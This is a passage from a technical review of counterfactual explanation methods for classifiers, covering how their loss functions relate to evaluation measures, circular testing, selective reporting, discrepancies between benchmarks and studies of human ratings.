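This holds for λ above 0.5. For smaller weights, any move costs more than it gains, and x' stays at 0.

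For CEM on the same line, let the score for approval be x' and the score for refusal 1 − x', with β = 0.1, no margin and no autoencoder. The loss is then c · max(1 − 2x', 0) + 0.1x' + x'². As c increases, the loss is smallest at x' = c − 0.05 until x' reaches 0.5, and the minimum stays at 0.5 for any larger c.

| Weight (λ or c) | x' with the loss of Wachter and colleagues | x' with the loss of CEM |
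|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (refused) | 0.05 (refused) |
| 0.6 | 0.17 (refused) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 50, every result is valid, but the distance nearly doubles. The applicant, model and method stay the same, so the increase comes only from λ. A benchmark that ranks this method on proximity is therefore partly ranking the choice of λ. CEM doesn't have this problem on the line, because its first term doesn't reward going past the threshold.

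Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the score is close enough to the target, so the tolerance, rather than a preset weight, determines where the score ends up. If the target is 1 and the search accepts any score within 0.1 of it, a search that raises λ in small steps will stop at a score of about 0.9.

The target matters just as much. In an experiment on diabetes, the aim was to find changes that would give a woman a risk score of 0.5. On the line, a target of 0.5 puts the minimum at 0.5 − 1/(2λ), just short of the threshold for every λ. The three published counterfactuals all have a score of 0.51, so if the women's original scores were higher, the search stopped just short there too. Those scores are reasonably close to the target, but a yes/no test at 0.5 would count all three counterfactuals as invalid.

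DiCE avoids this with a built-in margin. The first term of its loss reaches zero only when the logit reaches 1 towards the desired class, a probability of about 73%.

A designer can also put a measure in the rule that selects which step of the search to return. Among the steps that changed the decision, CEM and the prototype-guided method return the one with the smallest elastic net. Suppose the threshold is at 0.5 on the line, the prototype is at 0.8, and the search moves towards it from 0. The selection rule returns the first point past the threshold instead of one near the prototype. With many features, the prototype still affects the result through the direction of the search, but the rule favours small changes more strongly than the loss does. A measure is therefore only held out if it appears in neither the loss nor the selection rule.

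### What "gaming a measure" can mean

The complaint that methods game their measures covers at least three different charges:

- Open pursuit of an aim. The designers say they want small changes, and their method minimises the size of the change. Reading the paper is enough to confirm this.
- Circular testing. The quantity in the loss is also the yardstick in the results. To show this, a critic has to compare the loss and the selection rule with the measures reported.
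- Exploitation. The score improves while the explanation gets worse. To show this, a critic needs some sign of quality that doesn't come from the score, and has to find that the two move in opposite directions.

Exploitation is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it.

A method that openly minimises distance is easy to defend, because Guidotti's definition of a counterfactual explanation includes a minimal difference between x and x'. Without a distance term, a method could give every refused applicant the same counterfactual, such as a millionaire's profile, however different their own circumstances were. Wachter and colleagues also want to give a person just enough information to alter the decision, without requiring her to understand the model.

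This defence justifies having a distance term, but it doesn't make MAD-scaled L1 the right measure for comparing different designers' methods, because the definition leaves the choice of distance open. Wachter and colleagues also note that their search is essentially the one that produces adversarial examples in images, and argue that it is at least as important for x' to come from a "possible world" as to be close.

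### Tests that a method can hardly fail

Van Looveren and Klaise give a clear example of circular testing, which they acknowledge. They compared six versions of their loss on handwritten digits, generating 1,500 counterfactuals with each. They measured sparsity with the elastic net, which is also a term in every version of the loss. The version with only the elastic net and a term for changing the decision scored best on sparsity, a result they call "not surprising".

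Their main result is less circular, because IM1, the ratio of reconstruction errors from two autoencoders, isn't in the loss. Adding the prototype term to that simplest version improved IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16. Adding the autoencoder term instead improved it only to 1.36, although that term minimises a reconstruction error directly. The prototype term is still closely related to IM1, since both reward resemblance to the new class, and on the digits both depend on autoencoders.

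In a second experiment, on tumour measurements, the method used a real case from the other class as its prototype and needed no autoencoder. IM1 still improved, from 2.07 to 0.94. This is better evidence than the first experiment that the prototype helps, although the test covered only 19 tumours and Van Looveren and Klaise devised IM1 themselves.

Validity can be circular too. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the changes CEM found switched the model's decision in 100% of cases on all three of their data sets. But CEM's selection rule only accepts changes that switch the decision, so the test could only have failed where the search found nothing. In their other test, which is not circular, experts in procurement fraud reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted the features CEM identified as missing in 94.7% of cases. (No whole number out of 45 gives 94.7%, so this may be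 an average over several experts.) They could not compare this figure with another method's, because neither of the other two methods they tested identifies missing features.

*CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021) goes further and trains the model together with its explanations. Its loss has three terms: the model's error on the true labels, the failure of x' to get the opposite decision, and the squared distance between x and x'. During training, CounterNet feeds each counterfactual back through the model and adjusts the combined network so that the model gives the counterfactual the opposite decision. CounterNet's validity is at least 98.7% on all six data sets in the paper.

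The older methods in the comparison had to explain a separate model that Guo and colleagues trained only for accuracy. CounterNet's own model was trained to agree with its explanations, an advantage that no method for explaining an existing black box can have. Guo and colleagues regard this as the point of the design, and the model is almost as accurate as the separate one (82.8% against 83.1% on Adult). Their argument is reasonable for a bank building a new model, but the result can't show that CounterNet explains a given model better than the other methods do.

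Circular tests are still useful when a method fails them. In the same comparison, the method of Wachter and colleagues, whose loss contains only validity and distance terms, produced valid counterfactuals for only 75.8% of the inputs from Adult. On the tumour data, its counterfactuals were also almost twice as far from the originals as those of the prototype-guided method (4.05 against 2.09), whose loss has additional terms. The search may optimise a term in the loss badly, and passing a circular test shows that it optimised the term well.

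### Looking for exploitation

Van Looveren and Klaise describe a case that looks like exploitation of the sparsity measure. A model values a house below £500,000, and the owner asks what would raise the valuation above that. The search adds bedrooms and changes nothing else, so it gets an excellent sparsity score. But the floor area is still typical of a cheaper house, so the rooms would be tiny.

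The tumour data give a real example of the same conflict. They contain three values, including the mean and the worst, for each of ten attributes, such as radius. The simplest loss gave the sparsest counterfactuals. Adding the prototype term worsened the sparsity score, but the method then changed relatively more values of the same attribute together. Van Looveren and Klaise consider this a more sensible explanation, because if the worst radius rises, the mean should normally rise as well.

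Another experiment by Guo and colleagues seems to provide stronger evidence. They argue that people will ignore negligible changes, such as eating 700.5 grams of sugar a day instead of 700. They therefore undid every numerical change of 2 or less in each finished counterfactual and checked whether it was still valid. These are the results for the tumour data.

| Method | Valid as generated | Valid after undoing small changes |
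|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 69.9% |
| DiCE | 99.3% | 19.6% |
| Prototype-guided | 100% | 32.9% |
| CounterNet | 100% | 93.7% |

The three older methods changed all or nearly all of the 30 measurements. If most of those changes were negligible, the methods were exploiting the validity and proximity measures, getting good scores with explanations that nobody could use.

But the test doesn't show that the changes were negligible. The limit of 2 must apply in the original units, because the test would undo every change if the measurements ran from 0 to 1. In the original units, 18 of the 30 measurements, including smoothness and symmetry, vary by less than 2 across all the tumours in the data, so the test undoes any change to them, even one from the lowest value to the highest. A limit based on how much each measurement varies would have been more convincing. On two larger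 data sets, about home-equity credit and online courses, the same three methods lost almost no validity. Guo and colleagues also designed the test, and their own method did best on it.

The strongest example is still the nine that a network takes for a seven after an almost invisible change.

Whether a method is exploiting a measure also depends on what the explanation is for. In the line example, if customers are spread evenly and the neighbourhood used for the neighbour share has a radius of 0.2, lowering λ from 5 to about 1.7 moves x' from 0.9 to 0.7. The distance shrinks and all the neighbours still get the loan. Lowering λ further to 1 moves x' to 0.5, where half of the neighbours are refused. The move from 0.7 to 0.5 improves the distance score but makes the explanation worse for an applicant who may fall slightly short of the advice. It makes the explanation better for a developer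 who wants to know exactly where the threshold lies. A developer would also find the house with the tiny rooms useful, because it shows that extra bedrooms alone can fool the model.

### Selective reporting

Even when the loss and the test are sound, results can mislead if researchers choose which ones to report. Stefanowski writes that papers introducing a method generally show it to be better on selected measures. Guidotti adds that these papers typically compare the new method only with that of Wachter and colleagues and with variants of itself.

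Stępka and colleagues, including Stefanowski, write instead that most papers introducing a method report no benchmark comparison with earlier ones. The two descriptions can't both be true of most papers unless practice changed between 2024 and 2026, and neither is backed by a count.

The four papers that present the losses above are too few to settle this, but they show that practice varies. Wachter and colleagues give examples but no scores. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare CEM with two methods that highlight important features and don't produce counterfactuals. Van Looveren and Klaise compare versions of their own loss, although one version closely resembles CEM's loss. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the DiCE paper, compares DiCE with two earlier methods, variants of itself and LIME.

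The papers on DiCE and on prototypes also report measures on which their new term worsens the results. The prototype term makes counterfactuals less sparse, and DiCE's counterfactuals are farther from x than those of versions without the diversity term. Researchers who wanted to report only favourable results would have left these out. A paper can also be selective when it summarises its results. Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that CounterNet's counterfactuals are the closest, but their results show this on only three of the six data sets.

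Researchers who care about small changes will naturally both minimise distance and report it, so a resemblance between a paper's measures and its loss doesn't prove selective reporting. To prove it, a critic would need to know what the researchers measured and left out, or to count across many papers how often the reported measures match the loss and how often a new method does worse than others on the measures that don't match. The count by Keane and colleagues shows that coverage often goes unreported, but not why. Stefanowski also cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, only 5% of which focused explicitly on evaluating methods in depth, but this figure covers explanations of every kind.

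### DiCE's safeguard

The DiCE paper guards against circular testing by using evaluation measures that it calls "intentionally different" from the loss, so DiCE isn't guaranteed to do well on all of them. It singles out sparsity, which the loss doesn't contain. It also warns that no method can maximise both diversity and proximity, so the verdict depends on which matters more in a given application.

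Some measures differ more than others between the loss and the evaluation. Proximity has the same basic formula in both. According to the DiCE paper, the difference is that the search rescales numerical features to between 0 and 1, while the evaluation uses the original units. But dividing a feature's change by its MAD cancels the rescaling, as long as both are in the same units, so the two versions may be even more alike than the paper suggests.

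For diversity, the loss uses the determinant and the evaluation uses the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals. For sets of two counterfactuals, both measures rise with the distance between the two, so they rank the sets in the same order if they use the same distance. With three or more counterfactuals, the rankings can differ. If two counterfactuals are identical and the third is 3 away from them, the average distance is 2 and the determinant is 0. If all three are instead 1 apart from each other, the average falls to 1 but the determinant rises to 0.5. The determinant's ranking makes more sense here, because an applicant gains nothing from seeing the same advice twice.

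The choice of weights also links the loss to the evaluation. The DiCE paper sets λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying different values and evaluating the diversity and proximity of the results. Neither measure is therefore fully held out, even if its evaluation formula differs from the one in the loss. Sparsity is held out for the basic version of DiCE, but not for the version that resets small numerical changes after the search to improve sparsity.

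The remaining measure, 1-NN accuracy, appears in neither the loss nor the later steps. DiCE scored up to eleven times as high as the versions without a diversity term on the diversity of numerical features, but it performed only about as well as they did on the 1-NN test on three of the four data sets. The extra diversity would have helped very little if the only purpose were to show a person where the model's boundary lies. DiCE still had a practical advantage, because the other versions often couldn't find the requested number of different valid counterfactuals.

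### When a held-out measure is not independent

A held-out measure helps less if it is correlated with a term in the loss. Suppose a method generates 100 candidates and returns the one with the best proximity. If the proximity scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen candidate is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. On a held-out measure that is linearly related to proximity, its expected advantage in standard deviations is about 2.5 times the correlation between the two measures.

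| Correlation with proximity | Expected advantage on the held-out measure |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −1.0 |

When proximity and a measure that the designers never used have a correlation of 0.8, the method keeps most of its lead on the unused measure. That lead mostly repeats the proximity result, so it adds little independent confirmation. Sparsity is therefore a doubtful check on a method that minimises L1 distance. If the two measures are uncorrelated, a lead on the unused one must come from something other than the selection for proximity, which makes it stronger evidence.

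A negative correlation causes the opposite problem. Where proximity and discriminative power conflict, a method's success in finding close counterfactuals lowers its score on discriminative power. A measure left out of the loss is a fair test only if the person receiving the explanation also has a reason to want what it measures. Someone looking for errors in her data may have no use for a high neighbour share.

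Designers can also adopt a held-out measure, and then it is no longer held out. Stępka and colleagues pool the counterfactuals of several methods and pick one by its scores on several measures. In their worked example, these are proximity, plausibility and discriminative power, which are also among the measures in their experiments. Good scores on those three mainly confirm that their selection rule works. Stability is a better test of the counterfactuals it selects, and so is sparsity, to the extent that it differs from proximity.

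## What benchmarks find when every method faces the same measures

In a benchmark, one team runs many methods on the same data and scores them on the same measures, so a method's designers can't choose how it is judged. If methods do well mainly on the measures they optimise, each should lead on those and fall behind on the rest.

### Specialists in Guidotti's benchmark

Guidotti trained a random forest and a neural network on each of four tabular data sets: Adult, COMPAS, FICO and the German credit data. He explained 100 test inputs for each of the eight models, running the methods with their default settings. He averaged the results over all data sets and models because he considered the differences between them minor.

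| Method | What its design favours | Where it was among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | small distance | distance, plausibility |
| Prototype-guided | small distance, resemblance to the new class | distance, plausibility |
| CEM | small and few changes, low autoencoder error | number of changes, plausibility |
| Brute force | changes to at most two features | number of changes, discriminative power, actionability |
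| DiCE | diversity, small distance | diversity, discriminative power |
| CBCE | copying changes from pairs of real cases | diversity, discriminative power, actionability |

Every method with a clear aim did well at it, as predicted, but none did well on every measure. DiCE lets users list the features that must not change but doesn't check its results against the list, and few of its counterfactuals were actionable. Of the methods compared, CBCE gave similar applicants the least similar counterfactuals.

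But the methods also did well on measures they don't optimise. The loss function used by Wachter and colleagues has no plausibility term, and DiCE's has no term for discriminative power. CBCE, which has no loss function, was among the best on three measures.

The distance results need some caution, because CEM, the prototype-guided method and that of Wachter and colleagues often returned nothing.

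In a smaller experiment, changing the objective did change the scores. Guidotti ran Growing Spheres and a nearest-neighbour lookup several times, changing only the distance that guided the search. Cosine distance compares the proportions between values and ignores their overall size. When he used it for the numerical features, the counterfactuals were more diverse but lay farther from x than with Euclidean distance.

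In Guidotti's comparison, the methods that best balanced similarity, diversity and plausibility were ones that build counterfactuals from real cases. He tentatively suggests trying this kind of method first.

### Distance against neighbour share

Stępka and colleagues ran nine methods on the same four data sets, with one neural network for each, and reported the results for each data set separately. These are the results for seven of the methods on the Adult data set, ordered from the closest counterfactuals to the most distant.

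| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Neighbour share (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Cadex | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| DiCE | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Prototype-guided | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| Fimap | 2.12 | 0.59 |
| Growing Spheres | 2.87 | 0.47 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.36 | 0.84 |

(The other two methods are FACE and ActionableRecourse. The paper seems to have swapped their rows, because their coverage figures contradict its own counts of valid counterfactuals.)

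Distance and neighbour share conflict strongly on three data sets, but the conflict is uncertain on the fourth. The rank correlation between the two measures is 1 if methods with larger distances always have higher shares, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Calculated from the published averages, it is about 0.8 on Adult (whether or not the two doubtful rows are swapped), about 0.8 on FICO and 0.95 on the German credit data. On COMPAS it is only 0.07, or 0.53 without the row that seems to describe a single person.

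FACE closely fits the prediction that methods score well on what they optimise. It looks for real cases in well-populated regions, and it had the best plausibility on COMPAS, the German data and FICO, and on Adult too if the rows are indeed swapped. On FICO, however, it changed about 18 of the 23 features, and its counterfactuals were actionable for only 3% of applicants.

The prototype-guided method poorly fits the pattern that methods score well on what they optimise. Its loss has two terms meant to make x' realistic, but it ranked seventh of nine on plausibility on both Adult and the German data. On FICO, it produced the closest counterfactuals of any method.

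A method with a bad average on one measure can still be useful. Stępka and colleagues also counted how many of each method's counterfactuals are on the Pareto front for distance, plausibility and neighbour share. A counterfactual is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. On Adult, the method of Wachter and colleagues produced about five valid counterfactuals per applicant, of which 1.54 on average were on the front. DiCE produced 20 per applicant, but on average only 0.52 were on the front.

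The paper also reports an average rank for each method, but these ranks don't seem to follow from the scores. On the German data, Growing Spheres is eighth of the nine methods on four of the seven measures. Even if it were first on the other three, its average rank would be 5, but the table gives 2.71.

### Why a distance-minimising method came last

The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises distance, yet its counterfactuals are the most distant in the Adult table. They are also the most distant on the German data, at 11.67 against 7.65 for the next worst method, and on FICO, at 6.66 against 2.34. On COMPAS, two methods do worse. In Guidotti's benchmark, however, the method was one of the two with the closest counterfactuals.

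The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain this.

Stępka and colleagues used a different distance, HEOM, which counts each changed category as 1 and divides each numerical change by the feature's range. The usual formula squares these amounts, adds them up and takes the square root, but the printed values look more like plain sums. FACE, which returns real cases, changes 8.12 features on average on the German data. The usual formula would therefore give it an average distance of at most about 2.85, but the table gives 5.05.

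If the distances are plain sums, dividing them by the number of features changed gives the average change per feature. On FICO, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 18.4 features for a total distance of 6.66, an average of about 36% of each feature's range. The prototype-guided method's average was about 8%. Another distance measure might narrow this gap, but it could hardly make changes of 36% look small.

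When a method needs one-hot encoding, converting its result back can turn a small change in the encoded columns into a new category. On the German data, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 14.65 features on average. Only seven features are numerical, so on average at least 7.65 of the changes were to categorical features. Each of these adds 1 to the distance, so together they make up about two thirds of the total of 11.67. Categories could therefore explain much of the German result. But Guidotti also used one-hot encoding for this method, and the FICO data has no categorical features.

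Most methods return only one counterfactual, and Stępka and colleagues wanted more. For this method and the prototype-guided one, they added random samples of the counterfactuals that the search had found but not selected, because these might do better on measures the method doesn't optimise. If the published averages include these candidates, as they seem to, the row doesn't show how the method performs when used as its designers intended.

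Sampling can't be the whole explanation either, because the same sampling was applied to the prototype-guided method, which still had the closest counterfactuals on FICO. Sampling does harm only if the search passes through points far from x.

**Different software.** Guidotti used the ALIBI software library's version of the method, which starts the search at x itself, whereas Wachter and colleagues started from a random point. Stępka and colleagues used three libraries, including ALIBI, and don't say in the main text which one supplied this method. A search from a random point could easily pass through distant candidates, and sampling would then keep some of them.

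The other scores also suggest that the search strays far from x. On the German data and FICO, the method's counterfactuals combine a high neighbour share with poor plausibility, like the one at 100 in the earlier example. The method also gives similar applicants the least similar counterfactuals on the three data sets where it comes last on distance. In Guidotti's benchmark, by contrast, the method is highly stable, which he attributes to ALIBI starting at x.

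The most likely cause therefore seems to be a distant search combined with sampling, with categories also contributing on the German data. Scoring only the final counterfactual from each library would test this. Until someone does that, the 11.67 is poor evidence about the method and gives no reason to think that minimising distance fails.

### One name, several programs

The same method also changes position in other benchmarks. In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five methods, including ALIBI's version of the method of Wachter and colleagues. They used nine networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and requested every possible target class.

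| Benchmark | Data | Position of the method of Wachter and colleagues on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti | four tabular sets, averaged | one of the two closest |
| Stępka and colleagues | Adult, German, FICO | last |
| Stępka and colleagues | COMPAS | seventh of nine |
| *CEL* | tabular classification | among the closest |
| Kareem and colleagues | MNIST | first of five |
| Kareem and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | fourth of five |

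On MNIST, the method had an average L2 distance of 5.4, and no other method was below 15. On CIFAR-10, its average was 32.1, about twice that of the closest method. Both results came from the same software, so the data and the networks can matter as much as the software.

DiCE's results vary too. In Guidotti's demonstration with the 24-year-old applicant, DiCE's three counterfactuals changed 5, 12 and 6 features. On the same German data, Stępka and colleagues report an average of 1.93 changed features. Such a large gap seems more likely to come from different versions or settings of the software than from an unusual applicant.

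Running times differ even more. In Guidotti's benchmark, every method in the table above except brute force averaged more than a minute, including Wachter and colleagues' method. *CEL* reports under a second for that same method. Faster hardware alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Kareem and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, complain that benchmarks often use different implementations of the same methods and measures, which makes reliable comparison impossible. In their own experiments, some methods ran only in PyTorch and others only in Keras, two frameworks for building neural networks, so they had to train most networks twice. The two versions differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points, so the methods weren't always explaining the same model.

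For one MNIST network, they instead converted a single set of weights for use in both frameworks. ALIBI's version of Wachter and colleagues' method failed on almost every input to that network, but not on any other network. Its average success rate on MNIST was 61%, fourth of the five methods. If that average gives all six MNIST networks equal weight, leaving out the converted one would raise it to about 73%. The best method's published average is 69%, though that might also change without the converted network.

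Averages can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Kareem and colleagues cite earlier work showing that averages can unfairly favour one method, and their own results vary widely by target class. PIECE, a method that uses a generative model, turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. It succeeded 27% of the time over all pairs of digits, but it could turn 79% of the images into at least one other digit. A researcher who counted only the easiest target for each image would therefore report a success rate almost three times as high as one who tested every target.

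*A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) tested 10 algorithms on 22 data sets with 9 measures. According to Guidotti, its methods and measures don't overlap with his, and it focuses more on proximity. The rankings from one study therefore can't be used to confirm or refute those from the other.

CARLA, a software library for benchmarking counterfactual methods, makes it easier for studies to use the same methods and measures by providing several of each. Guidotti's benchmark includes all the methods tested with CARLA. *CEL* objects that CARLA doesn't standardise the models, data preparation or constraints on features, so two teams using it can still run different experiments. *CEL* presents a rival library, but its objection is consistent with the discrepancies above.

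### Does a density score favour methods that search by density?

*CEL* (July 2026) fixes all of these choices for 14 methods and 18 data sets. It trains each model on four fifths of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this five times so that every case is in the test set once. The classification results are averages over logistic regression and a neural network.

*CEL* measures plausibility by the log-likelihood of x' under a masked autoregressive flow, a kind of normalising flow. It also uses these flows for the methods that need a density model. One of the 14 methods, PPCEF, uses a normalising flow to find its counterfactuals, so it may be searching with the same kind of model that later scores them, or even with the same fitted copy.

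*CEL* justifies its choice of flow by citing tests in the paper that introduced PPCEF, and the two papers share two authors. The choice may still be sound, because a good density model helps both to find and to recognise plausible counterfactuals. But PPCEF's high plausibility score comes from a largely circular test, and mainly confirms that its search works.

The other results suggest that this advantage is limited. CCHVAE, which uses a different kind of generative model, also scores high on log-likelihood. *CEL* says that SACE, a method based on real cases, stays closest to the data overall. This seems to refer to another measure, the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data surround x' with how densely they surround its neighbours. If so, the leading method changes when the measure no longer resembles PPCEF's own objective.

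*CEL* could check this directly, because the library also includes simpler density models. If PPCEF kept its lead when scored with one of those, the result would be much more convincing.

PPCEF also does well on other measures. Among the seven methods that *CEL* compares in detail, it has almost perfect validity and the second-closest counterfactuals, behind CADEX. SACE achieves its plausibility at much larger distances. DiCE changes the fewest features. Some methods therefore give up a lot for their speciality but others give up little, so the pattern is weaker than predicted.

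When the model predicts a number, *CEL* finds that the method of Wachter and colleagues gives much more plausible counterfactuals than CEARM, although its loss has no plausibility term. The paper concludes that this method "dominates across all metrics" on these tasks, but it is compared only with CEARM there, and the two are about equally accurate.

Kareem and colleagues report that the prototype-guided method has the best IM1 of the five methods on both image data sets but the worst IM2, although its own designers proposed both measures. It also scores worst on Moran's I, which Kareem and colleagues introduce as a check on counterfactual images. Moran's I is close to 1 when neighbouring pixels have similar values and close to 0 when their values look random. The method scores 0.50 on both data sets, while the others score at least 0.68 on MNIST and 0.82 on CIFAR-10. In one example, the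 method added a checkerboard pattern to a corner of the image.

These measures are all meant to capture plausibility, but they hardly agree on individual images. Across more than 22,000 MNIST counterfactuals, similarity to real images of the target class has a rank correlation of 0.014 with IM1 and 0.26 with Moran's I. The prototype-guided method ranks as the most plausible of the five on IM1 and the least plausible on Moran's I, so a designer who reported only one of these measures could present it as either.

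*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) also reports poor results for the prototype-guided method on tabular data. Counterfactuals from this method and DiCE resembled the data as a whole reasonably well, but not the class they were meant to belong to. The paper concludes that both methods favour sparsity over realism within the class. This is weak evidence by itself because the paper proposes a rival method. But it agrees with the prototype-guided method's poor plausibility on Adult and the German data, and suggests that a prototype term in the loss doesn't guarantee a realistic member of the new class.

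### Different methods, different explanations

Two methods with similar average scores can give the same applicant different advice. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) compared ten counterfactual methods and two methods of other kinds on 40 data sets, with two models and over 192,000 explanations. They found "alarmingly high" disagreement, which seemed to depend mainly on the data set and the type of algorithm.

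*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten counterfactual algorithms produced widely varying explanations for one person in a set of Australian credit data. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that results differ most when methods optimise different quality measures. The loss a method optimises therefore affects both the advice a person receives and the method's place in a ranking.

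Counterfactual explanations can disagree and still all be true. If a raise and the repayment of a debt would each be enough to get the loan, the counterfactuals describing those changes are both true. By contrast, two methods can't both be right if one ranks income as the most important factor in a decision and the other ranks debts first.

Different answers give an applicant more choice, but they become a problem when the person choosing the explanation and the person receiving it have different interests. Brughmans and colleagues contrast a doctor and patient, who usually want the same result, with a bank and an applicant it has refused. They found that someone with access to several counterfactuals could include or leave out features as they wished. A bank whose model relied on gender could therefore run several methods and give the applicant an explanation that mentions only her income.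 The explanation would be valid and might score well on distance and sparsity. The bank could also defend its choice of method by citing a benchmark, since most methods come first on something.

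## Whether the measures agree with human judgement

If people consistently preferred the counterfactuals that one measure ranks first, researchers could use that measure to settle the disagreements between benchmarks, but few have checked whether people do. Keane and colleagues reported in 2021 that only 21% of the 100 methods they surveyed had been tested on users. Their detailed figures suggest 25%, since 25 of the 100 papers that introduced a method tested it on people. The 21% matches 25 out of all 117 papers they examined. Only 7 of the 100 compared methods with one another in user tests. The user studies typically compared giving people an explanation with giving them none, which can't show whether a closer or a sparser counterfactual is better.

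More user studies have appeared since then, but researchers have rarely scrutinised the formulas that estimate how much effort a person needs to follow the advice. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, write that nobody had seriously benchmarked them from both a computational and a human perspective.

A researcher can ask people whether an explanation satisfies them, test whether it helped them understand the model, or find out whether they follow the advice and get the result they wanted. The answers can differ. An applicant may be satisfied with an explanation that she has misunderstood, or understand that she needs $3,000 more income but have no way to earn it.

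### Seven measures and 167 raters

Liedeker and colleagues compared measures with people's ratings. They used the prototype-guided method to explain models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then chose 85 of the resulting counterfactuals that covered a wide range of scores on seven measures.

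Five of these measures are familiar: sparsity, proximity, closeness to the training data, the oracle score and the trust score. The sixth, which they call diversity, is how unrelated the changed features are to one another. The seventh, completeness, is how far the changes cover the five features that matter most to the model's prediction.

Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, shown as tables with the changes highlighted. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers into a combined quality score.

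Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality. Its correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The correlations for the other six measures were all below 0.1 in size.

The separate data sets gave conflicting results. In the mushroom data, sparsity, proximity, diversity and closeness correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. In the obesity data, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52. In the heart disease data, no correlation was significant.

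Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven measures, using five kinds of predictive model. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. Random forests did best, with an average of −0.474, while linear regression averaged −1.253.

### Did a high number mean a good rating?

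On the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues don't say whether they reversed this scale before their analysis, and the meaning of every correlation depends on whether they did.

| Result | Meaning if they reversed the scale | Meaning if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: more and larger changes go with lower numbers | people prefer small changes | people prefer large changes |
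| Obesity: higher completeness goes with higher numbers | people like changes to features the model relies on | people dislike them |
| All data: a higher trust score goes with higher numbers | people like what the trust score rewards | people dislike it |

Liedeker and colleagues interpret their results as in the middle column, but the average ratings they print seem to be unreversed. Understandability has the lowest average of the five, at 1.87. On the original scale, this means people found the explanations fairly easy to understand. On a reversed scale, it would mean most people found a short table with highlighted changes hard to understand.

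The researchers may have reversed the ratings only for the correlations, but the correlations give conflicting evidence about this. On mushrooms, counterfactuals with more changes got lower numbers for having enough detail. That makes more sense on the original scale, since a longer list of changes contains more detail. The obesity result makes more sense on a reversed scale, because on the original scale it would mean that people disliked changes to the features the model relies on, which would be odd.

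Until the authors clarify this, we can't tell from the study whether people prefer small changes. Its main finding is unaffected, because reversing the scale changes neither the size of a correlation nor how well the measures predict the ratings.

### What 25 to 30 explanations can show

The study by Liedeker and colleagues had 30 counterfactuals each for mushrooms and obesity, and 25 for heart disease, which they say is enough to detect correlations of about 0.5 or more. With samples this small, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in three. The heart disease results are therefore compatible with a moderate relationship between the measures and the ratings.

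Some of the significant correlations may also be false positives. Seven measures, six ratings (counting the combined score) and three data sets make 126 correlations, and about six of those would be significant by chance even if no measure were related to the ratings. The correlation of −0.64 is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the weakest of the reported correlations could easily be chance.

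Pooling all 85 counterfactuals makes smaller correlations detectable, but opposite correlations in different data sets can cancel out. Diversity, for instance, had negative correlations in the mushroom data set and positive ones in the obesity data set, and its pooled correlation was close to zero. The pooled result is good evidence against using diversity as a general measure of quality, but it doesn't show that diversity is irrelevant in every data set.

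The finding that additional measures make predictions worse is weaker than it sounds. Liedeker and colleagues illustrate it with one case, satisfaction on the heart disease data. The best random forest there used three measures and reached an R² of 0.33, and results declined beyond three or four measures. But each model in this test was trained on only 20 counterfactuals and tested on the other 5. A linear regression on all seven measures must estimate eight numbers from those 20 counterfactuals, so it would probably do badly even if every measure were informative. Liedeker and colleagues also call this case representative, although random forests had an average R² of 0.067 on it, well above their overall average of −0.474.

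A single method produced all the counterfactuals, so they may have been too similar in quality for the measures to distinguish. Differences are easier to detect in a benchmark, because it compares different methods, some of which may produce nonsense. The oracle score could be useless for ranking 30 reasonable explanations and still detect a method that makes adversarial changes.

### What satisfied people say they value

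In contrast, people's ratings of a counterfactual's other qualities predict their satisfaction with it well. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, who each rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. A linear regression predicting satisfaction from those seven had an R² of about 0.72 on counterfactuals that weren't used to fit it.

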